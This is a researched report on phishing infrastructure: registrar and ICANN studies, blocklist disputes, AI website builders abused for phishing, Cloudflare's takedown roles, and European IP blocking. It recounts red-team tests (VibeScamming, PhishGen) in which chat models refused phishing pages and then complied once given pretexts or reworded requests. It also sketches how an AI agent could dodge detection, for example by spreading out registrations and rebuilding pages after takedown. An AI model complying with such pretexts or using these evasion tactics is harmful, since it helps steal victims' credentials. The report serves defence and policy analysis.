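An API lets a customer's software deal with the registrar without anyone using a website, and it would also be the easiest way for an AI agent to buy a name. An increase of 401 per cent means about five times as many malicious names. ICANN warns that this is a correlation and that the study recorded what each registrar offered, which may differ from what each criminal used. The regression also doesn't control for a registrar's size. A large registrar is likely to have more malicious names simply because it has more names, so if large registrars are also more likely to offer an API, some of the fivefold difference reflects size. The result for free certificates also calls for caution, because most phishing sites use certificates and their operators have no obvious reason to avoid free ones. Nosyk and colleagues note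 that certificates appear in public logs, which makes detection easier, but paid certificates appear there too.

A second model partly avoids the size problem by comparing the malicious names with about 15,400 legitimate ones, sampled to match registrars' market shares. Each dollar of discount raised the odds that a name was malicious by about 1.3 per cent, and restrictions lowered them by about 19 per cent. These effects are much smaller than those in the first model. Payment methods and the ordinary price made no significant difference, which suggests that low prices and convenient payment attract honest customers as much as criminals.

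How well restrictions work also depends on how a registry applies them. According to ICANN, the registries for Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both check customers' identities, but .dk has little abuse while .cn remains among the most abused top-level domains.

Nosyk and colleagues tested registrars' defences by opening accounts and adding suspicious names to the shopping basket. Of 31 registrars, 26 sent a confirmation email, which an agent with a mailbox can answer, but only six checked that a phone number worked. Two refused names such as "facebook-login-page". Another registrar's automatic suggestions described facebook-login-page.company as suitable for an official Facebook login page. No registrar objected to a string of 20 random characters. Even a perfect filter for brand names would catch few of the attackers' domains, because only 8.4 per cent of those in Mashood and Nabeel's sample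 contained a brand name.

How quickly a registrar took down malicious domains had almost no relation to how many it attracted. ICANN's explanation is that phishers profit within hours, so they don't need a slow registrar. That may explain why it matters little whether a takedown takes ten minutes or four hours. But the study excluded domains that stayed up for more than a month, so it provides little evidence about registrars that ignore complaints altogether, as Trustname promised its customers it would.

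### How researchers link one name to others

The GNSO's proposed check on associated domains helps only if there are other domains to find. OCTO-044 found that 56.4 per cent of reported domains had at least one associated domain. Domain Brief's *Mehr als die Hälfte der gemeldeten Missbrauchsdomains ist mit anderen Domains verbunden* gives the share as 57 per cent for phishing and 43 per cent for malware and botnets, though the sample for malware and botnets was small.

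ICANN's researchers had no customer or payment records. They started from a reported name and searched public technical data in three ways:

| Method | What the linked names share | Share of reported names with a link |
|---|---|---|
| Batch registration | Registrar and name servers, registered within seconds of each other | 16.1% |
| Bulk registration | Registrar and name servers, registered within hours | 32.6% |
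| Bulk resolution | Numerical address and name servers, first in use within hours | 17.6% |

A machine-learning model then compared the spelling of the names and discarded links that looked coincidental. ICANN's *Associated Domain Discovery*, an earlier presentation of the work, shows the kind of group this method finds, such as bitordern, bitswapf and coinswapk, or parcels1, parcels2 and parcels3.

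The spelling check is necessary because many unrelated sites share the same infrastructure. Mashood and Nabeel found 587,784 of the attackers' domains, about 43 per cent, in Cloudflare's network, and two Cloudflare addresses each served more than 230,000 of them. An address shared by so many sites is almost no help in identifying who owns any one of them. The share of domains found at each provider also depends on the sample. Lim and colleagues traced 96.6 per cent of the phishing domains whose addresses they analysed in 2024 to Amazon.

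Looser definitions of a link give higher figures. Mashood and Nabeel counted any five attack domains sold by the same registrar on the same day as a batch, and 77.9 per cent of their domains belonged to a batch. At a registrar that sells thousands of names a day, domains bought by five unrelated criminals could easily be counted as a batch. Domain Brief's *Neue gTLDs stellen 15 Prozent der Domains* describes an October 2026 study in which the research firm Interisle attributed more than 11 million reported domains to bulk registration. The largest series had 11,213 names registered through NameSilo within 48 hours in May, but without customer data Interisle couldn't confirm that one buyer was behind each series.

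The ICANN method found only 4.6 per cent of the domains before the blocklists did, according to Domain Brief, mainly because many registries then sent ICANN their registration data just once a week. The researchers estimated that the share would rise to 10 per cent if the data were only 30 minutes old. Registrars can see accounts and payments in real time, and OSIR quotes the report's conclusion that checks inside the registrar would be faster.

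A careful agent could buy its names days apart, as well as varying registrars, name servers and wording. Nosyk and colleagues cite earlier work that found attackers could evade detection models by spreading registrations over several days with pauses in between. This takes longer, and the names registered first may be about to expire by the time the attacker needs them. Ordinary automation can also look suspicious. OSIR points out that an agency buying forty variations of a client's brand in one afternoon produces the same pattern of timing, name servers and spelling as a phishing campaign. The ICANN researchers began every search with a name already reported for abuse, so they never started from such a batch. OSIR has a commercial interest in making automated sales look respectable, but a registrar that treated volume alone as evidence of abuse would wrongly flag many honest buyers.

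### The dispute over blocklist data

All of these studies start with names that security companies or their scanners had flagged. The reliability of such lists became a matter of public dispute in June 2026, when Interisle estimated that criminals buy up to one in five new generic domains. According to Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market*, nearly 85 million generic names were registered in 2025, and 8.5 million of them, or 10 per cent, were on blocklists by mid-May 2026.

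The step from 10 to 20 per cent is a projection. CircleID's *DNS Abuse and Criminal Infrastructure*, by the consultant Andrew Campling, explains that Interisle expected later listings to raise the share to about 12 per cent. Interisle also cited ICANN research that found two unlisted associated names for every three on a list, and adding these raises 12 per cent to 20. Such ratios are unstable. In OCTO-044, the batch method found an average of 2.53 unlisted names for each reported one on commercial blocklists, but excluding a single campaign lowered the average to 1.54. On free blocklists, the same exclusion lowered it from 4.39 to 0.99.

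Christian Dawson, who runs the i2Coalition, a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, set out the industry's objections in CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*. Interisle counted every listing, including scams, domains advertised in spam, and names that the list's provider hadn't assigned to any type of abuse. Much of this falls outside ICANN's definition of DNS abuse. Dawson also argued that a listing isn't sufficient evidence for a suspension. A mail filter can block a domain on moderate suspicion because a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, whereas a suspension disables everything under the name. The registrar EuroDNS complained more bluntly in *ICANN 86* that the one-in-five figure relied on unverified reports and treated recent registration as a sign of risk in itself.

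Karen Rose and Greg Aaron of Interisle replied in CircleID's *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse* that security professionals build blocklists from observed abuse, and that the lists tend to understate the problem. Their best evidence concerns FUNNULL, a group under US sanctions. The FBI published a long list of FUNNULL's domains, and CircleID's *Cybercriminals Are Driving Significant Domain Name Market Demand* reports that only 57 per cent of them ever reached the blocklists. Interisle also searched three top-level domains and found 38 to 63 per cent more names that probably belonged to the same criminals as the listed ones.

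The FUNNULL comparison is persuasive about missing names because the FBI compiled its list independently, but it doesn't address the complaint that some names are listed without good reason. In August, according to Campling's summary of their post, ICANN's researchers cautioned against treating every blocklisted domain as confirmed abuse. Campling accepted the point but thought that uncertainty over the exact share didn't justify inaction, and recommended better identity checks on customers who buy in bulk.

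Dawson's second article, *The Question Isn't Whether the Harm Is Real*, published on CircleID, turned from the size of the problem to who should fix it. A count of bad domains doesn't show whether a registrar received usable evidence or how it responded. Counting domains also distorts the picture of fraud, he argued, because a phishing campaign with thousands of throwaway names looks enormous, while a larger fraud run through accounts on one social network may add a single domain or none. An AI agent that worked entirely through platform accounts would be undercounted in the same way.

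The objection to using listings as proof applies less to *INFERMAL*'s takedown times than to Interisle's totals. Every name Nosyk and colleagues timed went on hold or stopped resolving within a month, so a registrar or registry had presumably judged the evidence sufficient in most cases. Mashood and Nabeel had no such confirmation and relied on agreement among five scanners.

The choice of list also changes the estimate of how many sites are live. Interisle's 8.5 million names average about 23,000 a day, nearly six times the 4,000 in OCTO-044. OCTO-044 counted recently registered names listed for phishing, malware or botnets during one week, while Interisle included other kinds of abuse and kept counting for months after registration. At Interisle's rate, about 1,100 listed names would be live at any moment if each lasted 70 minutes, and about 268,000 if each lasted 11.5 days. Lifetimes in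 this wider group are probably longer than the phishing studies suggest, because it includes scams and spam that ICANN's contracts don't require registrars to suspend.

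## Phishing pages hosted by AI website builders

A phishing page doesn't always need its own domain name. An AI website builder turns a written request into a working site and publishes it on a subdomain of the builder's domain, such as example.lovable.app. As with any platform that provides subdomains, only the builder can take down a single page, but it can also refuse to make the page.

### What security firms found on v0 and Lovable

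In July 2025 the identity company Okta reported that criminals had used v0, an AI website builder from the hosting company Vercel, to make phishing sites. *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (De la Hoz, 2025) describes copies of several brands' sign-in pages, including that of an Okta customer. The criminals also hosted the stolen logos on Vercel's servers, so the pages loaded nothing from addresses that a security filter might already flag. According to Axios' *Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds* (2025), Okta had not previously seen criminals use generative AI to create the phishing infrastructure itself. Vercel restricted access to the sites Okta had identified and worked with Okta on ways to report others.

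The numbers for Lovable, a builder that also hosts its customers' sites, were much larger. Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, published in August 2025, reports that the email security firm had detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable URLs in emails every month since February. One campaign that February included hundreds of thousands of messages and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Its Lovable page contained only a CAPTCHA, and visitors who solved it were sent to a fake Microsoft login page that captured passwords and login codes. In a smaller campaign in June, a fake UPS site on Lovable collected card details itself and sent them to a Telegram channel. The site came from a public Lovable project called "ups-flow-harvester", which other users could copy and adapt.

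If Lovable deletes the puzzle page, the links in the emails stop working, but the fake Microsoft page stays up and the attacker can send people there by another route. Deleting the UPS site, however, removes the page that collects the card details. Lovable removed the UPS project after Proofpoint reported it, and in the same week took down a cluster of password-stealing sites with hundreds of domains.

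Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (April 2025) compared how much help ChatGPT, Claude and Lovable gave a beginner who wanted to steal Microsoft passwords, with higher scores meaning more help. The researchers sent each the same scripted requests and answered refusals with excuses, such as claiming to be ethical hackers. ChatGPT and Claude both refused at first, complied when given an excuse, and scored 25 out of 50 for the opening stage. Lovable scored 50 because it built a convincing page at once. For hosting, Lovable scored 19 out of 20, Claude 11 and ChatGPT 4. Lovable's page was live at login-microsft-com.lovable.app before the researchers had asked about hosting.

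Lovable declined to store the stolen passwords in the first stage of the test, but the fake page was already online. It later provided the storage too, along with a dashboard for reading the passwords. The products have changed a great deal since April 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how they behave now. However, any builder that publishes a page as soon as it has made one can still refuse too late, after the page is online.

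### Reports of abuse through 2026

Security firm Netcraft's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* gives phishing figures for two unnamed builders. Reports about the first rose from fewer than 250 a month in January 2025 to more than 4,000 in October. Attacks using the second rose from roughly 10 a month to more than 1,500 over about a year, ending in March 2026. Legitimate use of these tools was growing too, so the figures don't show whether the proportion of malicious sites rose.

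AI-built sites are hard to count across the whole internet. A University of Virginia article cites a Netcraft count of 100,000 AI-built sites that impersonated almost 200 brands. Netcraft's analysts look for traces in a site's code, such as leftover to-do lists, and will miss sites whose creators removed them. The builder's subdomain is often the clearest sign that a site was built with AI.

Abuse has also spread to more platforms. DeHarty (2026), in *Steal Smarter, Not Harder*, reported a significant increase in phishing on Vercel, including fake job interviews with Nike, Adidas and Ferrari that led to a fake Facebook or Google login page. The security company Kaspersky found that attackers had started to exploit Tencent's EdgeOne Pages, as Davison (2026) reported in *Corporate phishing technique uses popular AI web development platform*.

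The most detailed recent case comes from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models that also hosts small web apps called Spaces. Aikido, a security firm, found 42 phishing pages there that impersonated 28 brands. DeepSite, Hugging Face's AI website builder, had made 29 of them, a figure also reported in *Hackers used Hugging Face’s AI site builder to create fake Microsoft login* (Ahmed, 2026). According to *Reputation Radar #22* (2026), a newsletter from the security company Reput.io, Aikido reported the pages on 16 October, and all of them were paused or offline by 29 October. Some may have gone down much earlier, but thirteen days is a long time for a phishing page to stay up.

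In these cases AI built the page, but none of the reports describes an AI agent running a scam site after its launch. The Hacker News' *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (2026) covers an October operation in which human operators captured passwords and login codes. An agent could take over some of that work, noticing that a page had gone down, ordering another and sending out the new link within minutes. The website builder would then get a similar request just after each removal, a pattern that should be easy to spot unless the agent changed accounts every time.

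### Why the registrar can't help, and what filters can do

If a bank complains to Lovable's registrar about a page on lovable.app, the registrar can only put the whole domain on hold, which also takes down the legitimate sites on it. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites a count by the security firm RedAccess of about 380,000 publicly accessible sites, apps and other items built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. ICANN's proposed check on associated domains wouldn't help, because the registrar's account records show which domains Lovable owns but contain no information about its users.

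Scammers can also attach their own domain to a site that the builder hosts, an option Lovable offered to paying customers in 2025. Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026) describes a copy of the security company's own website made with Vercel's AI tool, and says that a criminal needs only a domain name and a builder. If the domain was bought for the scam, the registrar can suspend it without affecting anyone else. The page may still be reachable at the builder's subdomain, so the builder has to act as well.

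Browsers can block a single subdomain. Google Safe Browsing, the list behind the warnings in Chrome, Firefox and Safari, can hold an entry for one page, one subdomain or a whole domain. An entry for login-microsft-com.lovable.app therefore doesn't block the rest of lovable.app. A DNS filter can also block one subdomain, because each has its own name, but it can't block a single page in a folder on a shared site, because DNS queries don't include the folder.

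Browsers use the Public Suffix List to identify subdomains that may belong to different owners. The list is a shared register of domain endings under which different people hold names, including familiar ones such as .co.uk and platform domains such as vercel.app. Its main purpose is to stop one customer's site from reading another's cookies, but security tools can also use it to judge each subdomain separately instead of having to trust or block all of a platform's customers together.

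A malicious subdomain is hard to spot before anyone reports it. New domains attract suspicion because they have no history, and they show up in zone files soon after registration. A new subdomain on a builder appears in no zone file, and it may not appear in the public certificate logs either, because one certificate can cover all of the builder's subdomains. It also benefits from the builder's reputation. *Reputation Radar #22* reports that Reput.io's service returned the attackers' own domains from several recent campaigns as unknown. But any page on Hugging Face's hf.space inherits the popularity of the parent site. Reput.io now marks all such pages "investigate", which warns an analyst but doesn't separate the scams from the rest.

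The wording of the subdomain sometimes reveals a scam. Gen Digital lists examples such as coinbase-wallet-verify.replit.app and microsoft-teams-login.elementor.cloud. A browser used by the general public can't reasonably block a builder's whole domain, but a company can do so for its own staff, with exceptions for approved sites. Proofpoint suggests that organisations consider such a policy.

### Refusing to build the page

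A registrar sees a domain name, the customer's contact details and a payment, while a builder also has the request that produced the page, the page's code and everything else the account has made. Attackers on DeepSite made incriminating requests for pages that would stay hidden from search engines and automated scanners, and some wanted the page to reject the first password so that the victim would type it again. An outside scanner might find nothing on such a page, but the builder can read the request and the code. Hugging Face had this evidence on its own service, but the pages stayed up until Aikido reported them.

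Account records make it easier to find related pages. *Reputation Radar #22* also describes 3,501 malicious Spaces that the software company JFrog traced to about 175 Hugging Face accounts. The Spaces advertised video game cheats and led visitors to malware. Closing one of these accounts would remove about 20 pages on average. But new accounts are easy to create. Netcraft found builders that ask only for an email address, and most accept free webmail. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, describes one that published sites without checking an email address or phone number.

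Takedowns have limited effect because replacement pages are so easy to make. Netcraft reports a median takedown time of 33 minutes across all kinds of phishing. If an attacker starts building a replacement as soon as a page is taken down and finishes in 30 seconds, some page will be live more than 98 per cent of the time. A takedown still disrupts the attack, because the new page has a new address and the links in messages already sent stop working. Refusing a page before publication is better for the victims, because nobody receives a working link.

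In July 2025, Lovable began checking requests as users type them and scanning published sites daily. It later brought in Guardio, whose researchers had rated it poorly, to detect malicious sites as users create them. Guardio says this lets Lovable remove the sites before visitors arrive. Because Guardio is describing its own product, its claim needs to be backed by figures on how many scam sites get through.

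Other evidence suggests that checking requests is not enough. *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models for copies of the Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo login pages, and reworded many of the requests to get around safeguards. The models complied with 96.8 per cent of the requests. GPT-5 refused the most, about 19 per cent, and when it did comply it usually produced a generic login page without the brand's name. The study tested models directly, without the extra filters a builder can add, and most of the models are now old. But Netcraft's staff also had little difficulty using the builders themselves to make working copies of a postal service's site and a streaming service's site, both of which they kept offline.

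A second check at publication would catch some of what the first one misses. Requests for "a clean login page" and then a different logo may each seem innocent, but the finished page can show Microsoft's branding and a form that sends passwords to a Telegram channel. These checks will sometimes flag honest customers who want a "sign in with Microsoft" button or a page for a staff training exercise. Such a mistake usually means a delay and an explanation for the customer, while a registrar's mistake can take down a working business and its email. A builder can therefore refuse on weaker evidence than a registrar needs for a suspension.

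### The same page without the builder

A scammer refused by every AI website builder can still have an open-weight model write the page. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own hardware, so no company sees the request. De la Hoz noted that free copies of the v0 application were already on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025.

Ji and colleagues tested whether the pages that models wrote worked by entering made-up passwords and checking whether the page saved them. Only 38.7 per cent did. "Uncensored" models, which are open-weight models altered to remove their refusals, rarely scored above 45.4 per cent. Of the phishing kits that the researchers collected from real attacks, 57.8 per cent worked, though three of the models beat that, with 70.9 to 89.7 per cent. The low scores probably understate what models can do now, because open-weight models have improved since and the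 researchers didn't allow anyone to repair the code by hand. An agent that tests its own work could fix many of the failures.

Criminals could get a phishing page long before AI builders existed, so refusals by the builders mainly stop people who can't manage a phishing kit or run a model themselves. Netcraft points out that renting a kit leaves a payment trail for police to follow, whereas a free builder account leaves very little. Pushing scammers back to kits would have some value for that reason alone.

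The scammer would also lose the free, trusted address. If they upload the page to an ordinary host under a newly bought domain, the registrar and the host can both act against it without harming other customers.

| How the scammer publishes the page | Who can refuse to write it | Who can take down this page alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI builder, on the builder's subdomain | The builder or its model supplier | The builder |
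| AI builder, on the scammer's own domain | The builder or its model supplier | The builder; the registrar can suspend the name |
| Open-weight model, ordinary host, scammer's own domain | Nobody | The host; the registrar can suspend the name |
| Open-weight model, free subdomain on a hosting platform | Nobody | The platform |

The last row is the hardest for defenders, because the scammer avoids the refusal and keeps the trusted address. Scammers already host pages from other sources this way. Of the 42 phishing pages Aikido found on Hugging Face, 13 didn't come from DeepSite, so a perfect filter on DeepSite's requests would have missed them. Hugging Face could still have checked those pages at upload, using the files and the account's history.

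## Cloudflare as a takedown point

Cloudflare can relay a scam site's traffic, host its pages, sell its domain name and answer its visitors' DNS queries. Its power over the site differs in each role. It is best known for its CDN, which serves millions of websites, including some run by criminals. Cloudflare came first in the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* ranking of hosting networks for May to July 2026.

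### How Cloudflare handles complaints

Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse* describes a different procedure for each service, and its *Transparency Report H2 2025* gives figures for July to December 2025.

| Role | Response to a valid complaint | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relay (CDN and security) | Forwards the complaint to the site's operator and host; adds a warning page if it finds phishing or malware | 427,125 actions against phishing and similar abuse |
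| Host | Removes the content or disables access to it | 177,864 phishing reports acted on, plus 237,822 phishing actions on its own initiative |
| Registrar | Adds a warning page through the relay, or suspends the name if it can't | 3,310 actions against phishing and similar abuse |
| Public DNS resolver | Contests blocking orders or complies by other means | No content blocked so far |

Most complaints concern sites that Cloudflare only relays. Cloudflare tells the host the origin server's address so that the host can find the page. This works if the host is honest, but a bulletproof host will ignore Cloudflare's message. Forwarding a complaint to the operator can also warn a criminal, so for some types of complaint the sender can ask Cloudflare not to forward it to the operator.

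Cloudflare's rules are stricter for content it hosts, on products such as Pages (websites), Workers (small programs) and R2 (file storage). They forbid content that "seeks to defraud the public" and the use of its platform as part of a malware command system. Cloudflare could delete the fake boot shop for fraud if it were on Pages, but if Cloudflare only relays the shop's traffic and finds no phishing or malware, it passes the complaint on.

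Reports of phishing on Cloudflare's hosted products almost doubled, from 131,405 in the first half of the year to 258,592 in the second. The share Cloudflare resolved automatically rose from 62 to 89 per cent, with a median time of under an hour in the second half. Hosted complaints of all kinds that staff had to handle took a median of 154 hours, including the time customers get to respond. If AI agents multiply the number of phishing pages, the automated system can probably keep up better than the staff can. Its error rate is harder to judge because, although Cloudflare received only 840 counter-notices and appeals over phishing, a small business may never learn that it can appeal.

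Cloudflare also looks for connected accounts, and while handling copyright complaints it automatically ended R2 storage for 59,843 of them. The associated domain check proposed at ICANN would have registrars do something similar.

The resolver, 1.1.1.1, is a free lookup service that anyone can use instead of their internet provider's. Cloudflare resists blocking sites there because a block would apply to users worldwide. When courts order a block, Cloudflare prefers to use its CDN to block visitors from the country concerned, which works only if the site uses the CDN.

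A Paris court has accepted Cloudflare's decision not to block pirate sites through its public DNS resolver, 1.1.1.1. The court had ordered Cloudflare to use any effective means to stop French users from reaching 37 domains linked to pirate streams of motor racing. The broadcaster Canal+ then asked for penalties of €50,000 per site per day because Cloudflare had not blocked the domains on the resolver. Van der Sar's *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties in France* reports that the court refused, relying on Canal+'s own statistics.

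On 15 July 2026, the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, dismissed Cloudflare's challenge to an order that the country's media regulator had issued under EU sanctions on Russia. EU DisinfoLab (2026), which studies disinformation, interprets the ruling as allowing authorities to enforce sanctions against internet infrastructure companies as well as publishers and platforms.

### What a site loses when Cloudflare drops it

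If Cloudflare stops relaying traffic for the boot shop, the origin server stays up, and the operator only has to point the domain name at it. Many customers also use Cloudflare's name servers, so the operator may first have to enter new ones at the registrar. These changes take a few minutes, and an AI agent with the passwords could make them without help, though DNS caching can delay their effect for some visitors by up to two days.

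Until the shop finds another CDN, anyone can look up its origin server's address and use it to complain directly to the host or flood the server with junk traffic. A new CDN solves both problems, though a careful operator would also change the server's address in case someone had recorded the old one.

Cloudflare argues against orders to block or drop sites on the grounds that sites can easily move. It says many of the domains US courts order it to drop have already left its service by the time it reviews the order. It received only one such order in the second half of 2025, covering five domains.

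Even a short interruption to a phishing site is useful, because the first few hours after the emails go out matter most. Anyone who clicks the link while the domain name still leads to Cloudflare gets a warning. A warning page can also interrupt malware that collects its instructions through Cloudflare's relay, unless the malware has a second address to try.

### RaccoonO365

RaccoonO365 was a subscription service for stealing Microsoft 365 passwords. It charged $355 for 30 days or $999 for 90, and supplied phishing emails and fake login pages. Microsoft said customers had stolen at least 5,000 sets of credentials in 94 countries since July 2024. Besides relaying traffic through Cloudflare, the operators ran scripts on Cloudflare Workers that blocked security scanners and let likely victims through to the phishing pages.

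Cloudflare had been removing RaccoonO365's domains one by one before it joined Microsoft in a larger operation in September 2025. A federal court order from New York allowed Microsoft to seize 338 domains. Cloudflare banned the domains it had identified, put warning pages in front of them, shut down the Workers scripts and suspended the accounts behind them. It began on 2 September, took further action over the next two days and finished on 8 September. Microsoft announced the operation on 16 September.

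The operators lost both the relay and, through a court order, their domain names, which made it harder for them to recover. If they had lost only the relay, they could have pointed the same names at another CDN.

The takedown didn't immediately put the operators out of business. They told subscribers on Telegram that they were scrapping the old links, and offered an extra week to anyone who moved to a new plan. They evidently could still reach their customers and expected to keep selling, though the message doesn't show how many customers stayed. In December 2025, Nigerian police arrested a man they described as the developer.

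At ICANN's average of $4.71 for a phishing domain, replacing all 338 domains would have cost about $1,600, less than the price of two 90-day subscriptions. The operators would also have had to open new accounts, set up the scripts again and send out new links. An AI agent could do much of that work, so account suspensions would slow it down less than they would human operators, unless Cloudflare recognised the replacement accounts.

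### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum known for organised harassment, much of it aimed at transgender people. In August 2022, campaigners pressed Cloudflare to stop serving it. Cloudflare first responded that withholding security services was the wrong way to deal with abhorrent content, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare responds to criticism over relationship with far-right websites*. The company had made exceptions for a neo-Nazi site in 2017 and the conspiracy forum 8chan in 2019. On 3 September it blocked Kiwi Farms too, citing an immediate threat to human life. The forum moved to DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, which also stopped serving it within days.

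Vu, Hutchings and Anderson tracked the forum's traffic and posts in *No Easy Way Out* (2024). The site was intermittently offline for several weeks as more companies withdrew their services. Some members moved to Telegram, and others used domains that the forum had previously abandoned. Users quickly returned once the main domain was working reliably, but traffic recovered to only about half its earlier level, and the numbers of posts and active users also fell by half. About 87 per cent of casual users left, compared with half of the core members.

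The study can't isolate Cloudflare's part in the decline because several companies acted during the same weeks. It shows that a site can stay online after losing its relay and still lose much of its audience. Phishing victims won't search for a page that has moved, but committed members will search for a forum's new address, and paying customers of a subscription service such as RaccoonO365 have a reason to do the same.

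Vu, Hutchings and Anderson doubt that pressure on service providers will close a site like this unless someone also arrests or otherwise stops the people who maintain it. If an AI agent maintained the site, an arrest might not be enough without also cutting off the agent's computer or its access to a model.

### Blocking shared addresses in Spain and Italy

When Cloudflare refuses to act against a site, or acts too slowly for the complainant, a court can order internet providers to block the site's IP address. But many unrelated sites share each Cloudflare address, so a provider that blocks the address blocks them all. Cloudflare can tell the sites apart by the name in each visitor's request.

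Internet providers in Spain have blocked addresses linked to pirate streams during football matches since February 2025. The football league, LaLiga, and the broadcaster Telefónica obtained the court order requiring this in Barcelona in December 2024. LaLiga's president said the providers block about 3,000 addresses every weekend.

The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a non-profit that measures censorship, tested the effects of the blocking between January and June 2026. *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* counts an address as blocked if it worked from Frankfurt but failed in more than 90 per cent of attempts on a Spanish network within the same hour. OONI then checked which of 9.2 million popular domains used the blocked addresses.

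The blocks affected 554,507 domains at some point, about 6 per cent of those tested. Of these, 501,305 were on 2,218 addresses in Cloudflare's main network, an average of 226 per address. Amazon's main network had almost twice as many blocked addresses but 11,647 affected domains, fewer than three per address. During most matches, blocking 4 to 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains within an hour. The affected sites included those of Amnesty International and the Australian Senate.

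The exact total is somewhat uncertain because OONI began its domain scans on 4 May and had to assume that sites used the same addresses during earlier matches. Van der Sar reports in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks* that Cloudflare partly sponsored the research and that LaLiga disputes its method. Even so, the number of bystanders is so large that an error in the total is unlikely to change the conclusion.

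Spanish courts have left the blocks in place. In March 2025 the Barcelona court rejected requests from Cloudflare and the security association RootedCON to annul the order. On 27 November 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear RootedCON's appeal because it lacked the special constitutional significance that Spanish law requires, so the court did not rule on whether the blocks are lawful. ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026) reports that the court also declined to hear Cloudflare's appeal. RootedCON has mentioned the European Court of Human Rights as a possible next step.

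Cloudflare argues, in response to LaLiga, that blocking IP addresses can't be precise. Its representative Alissa Starzak told TechRadar, for *La Liga's war on piracy is breaking the internet in Spain*, that some addresses may have hundreds of thousands or even millions of domains behind them. Cloudflare has also complained to the US government about "overbroad court orders" in Spain, according to TorrentFreak's *DDoS Guard*.

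Italy's Piracy Shield is an official platform through which rights holders can have domains and IP addresses blocked. In June 2025 it was blocking 18,849 domains and 10,918 IP addresses. APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) found that these blocks had also made 6,712 other domains completely unreachable and partly disrupted 402 more. It confirmed that 510 of these 7,114 domains had nothing to do with streaming. The rest may include pirate sites, so 7,114 is an upper estimate of the innocent sites it found.

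AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, ordered Cloudflare to take part in the blocking. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Cloudflare refused to join Piracy Shield, then argued that it couldn't see what it had to block without access to the platform. It did, however, block 33 domains for Italian visitors under three Italian copyright orders in the first half of 2025.

On 29 December 2025, AGCOM fined Cloudflare €14.25 million. AGCOM argued that a very large share of the blocked sites used Cloudflare, and that companies can't stay passive when pirates use their infrastructure on such a scale. Neowin's *Italy hits Cloudflare with €14 million fine over Piracy Shield non-compliance* reports that one commissioner, Elisa Giomi, voted against the fine.

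Cloudflare appealed the fine on 8 March 2026, according to *Standing up for the open Internet*, a post by Nemeroff and Terrell on the company's blog. The regional administrative court of Lazio rejected the appeal and upheld the fine in judgment 13201/2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine* dates the ruling to 24 June, while Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield* dates it to 17 July. Cloudflare called the decision deeply disappointing and said it would appeal again. It argues that Piracy Shield conflicts with EU law because private parties can block lawful sites without proper oversight or a right of appeal. The European Commission had also criticised the lack of oversight in a June 2025 letter, according to PPC Land.

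If a government blocked a shared Cloudflare address to stop an AI agent's scam site or command server, it would also block the other sites at that address. Cloudflare could block only the agent's site or server at its relay, but if it refused, the authorities would have to go to the registrar or the host to avoid affecting the other sites.

### Whether a relay should judge content

Cloudflare argues that complaints about content belong with the site's operator and host, who can remove the material. Removing a site's protection leaves the material online and makes the site easier to attack, so whoever can send enough junk traffic decides whether the site stays up. A company that drops one site for its views will also face demands to drop others. Cloudflare said in 2022 that after it dropped sites in 2017 and 2019, authoritarian governments increasingly pressed it to stop protecting human rights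 groups.

Critics reply that the relay helps harmful sites stay online. ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, argues that Cloudflare keeps extremist sites fast and protects them from attacks that would otherwise take them down. Spamhaus, which compiles blocklists, found sellers of bulletproof hosting using Cloudflare's name servers. It also found that, over several months, every domain it saw move to Cloudflare from one registrar was involved in phishing. Forwarding complaints achieves little when a criminal customer has chosen a host that ignores complaints.

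Cloudflare already makes some of these judgments. It acted 427,125 times against phishing and similar abuse on services where it didn't host the content, and it ended service to 1,337 domains over child sexual abuse material. But in 2025 it reported no voluntary terminations like that of Kiwi Farms. It can defend the difference, because a copy of a bank's login page on an unrelated domain is strong evidence of a crime, while deciding whether a forum is dangerous enough to drop requires a judgment about speech.

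Most of these AI-run operations are easier cases, because Cloudflare can act against an agent's phishing page or malware server without taking a position on anyone's opinions. The fake boot shop is harder, since Cloudflare, as a relay, can't tell from the page whether the boots will arrive. But if dozens of buyers report that they paid and received nothing, and the host doesn't respond, Cloudflare would have good grounds to apply the fraud rule it already uses for hosted sites. It would need to let the shop respond first, because a competitor could use an AI agent to fake those reports.

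### *Cox v. Sony* and providers that know about abuse

In the United States, providers now face less legal pressure to act when told that a customer is infringing copyright. In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it had repeatedly been told were pirating music. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion in 2019, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026.

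Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use its service that way. A copyright owner can prove this by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or designed the service for it. Knowing about the infringement and continuing to supply an ordinary service is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She warned that it undermined the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects providers from damages if, among other things, they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Providers have less need of that protection if they are unlikely to be liable.

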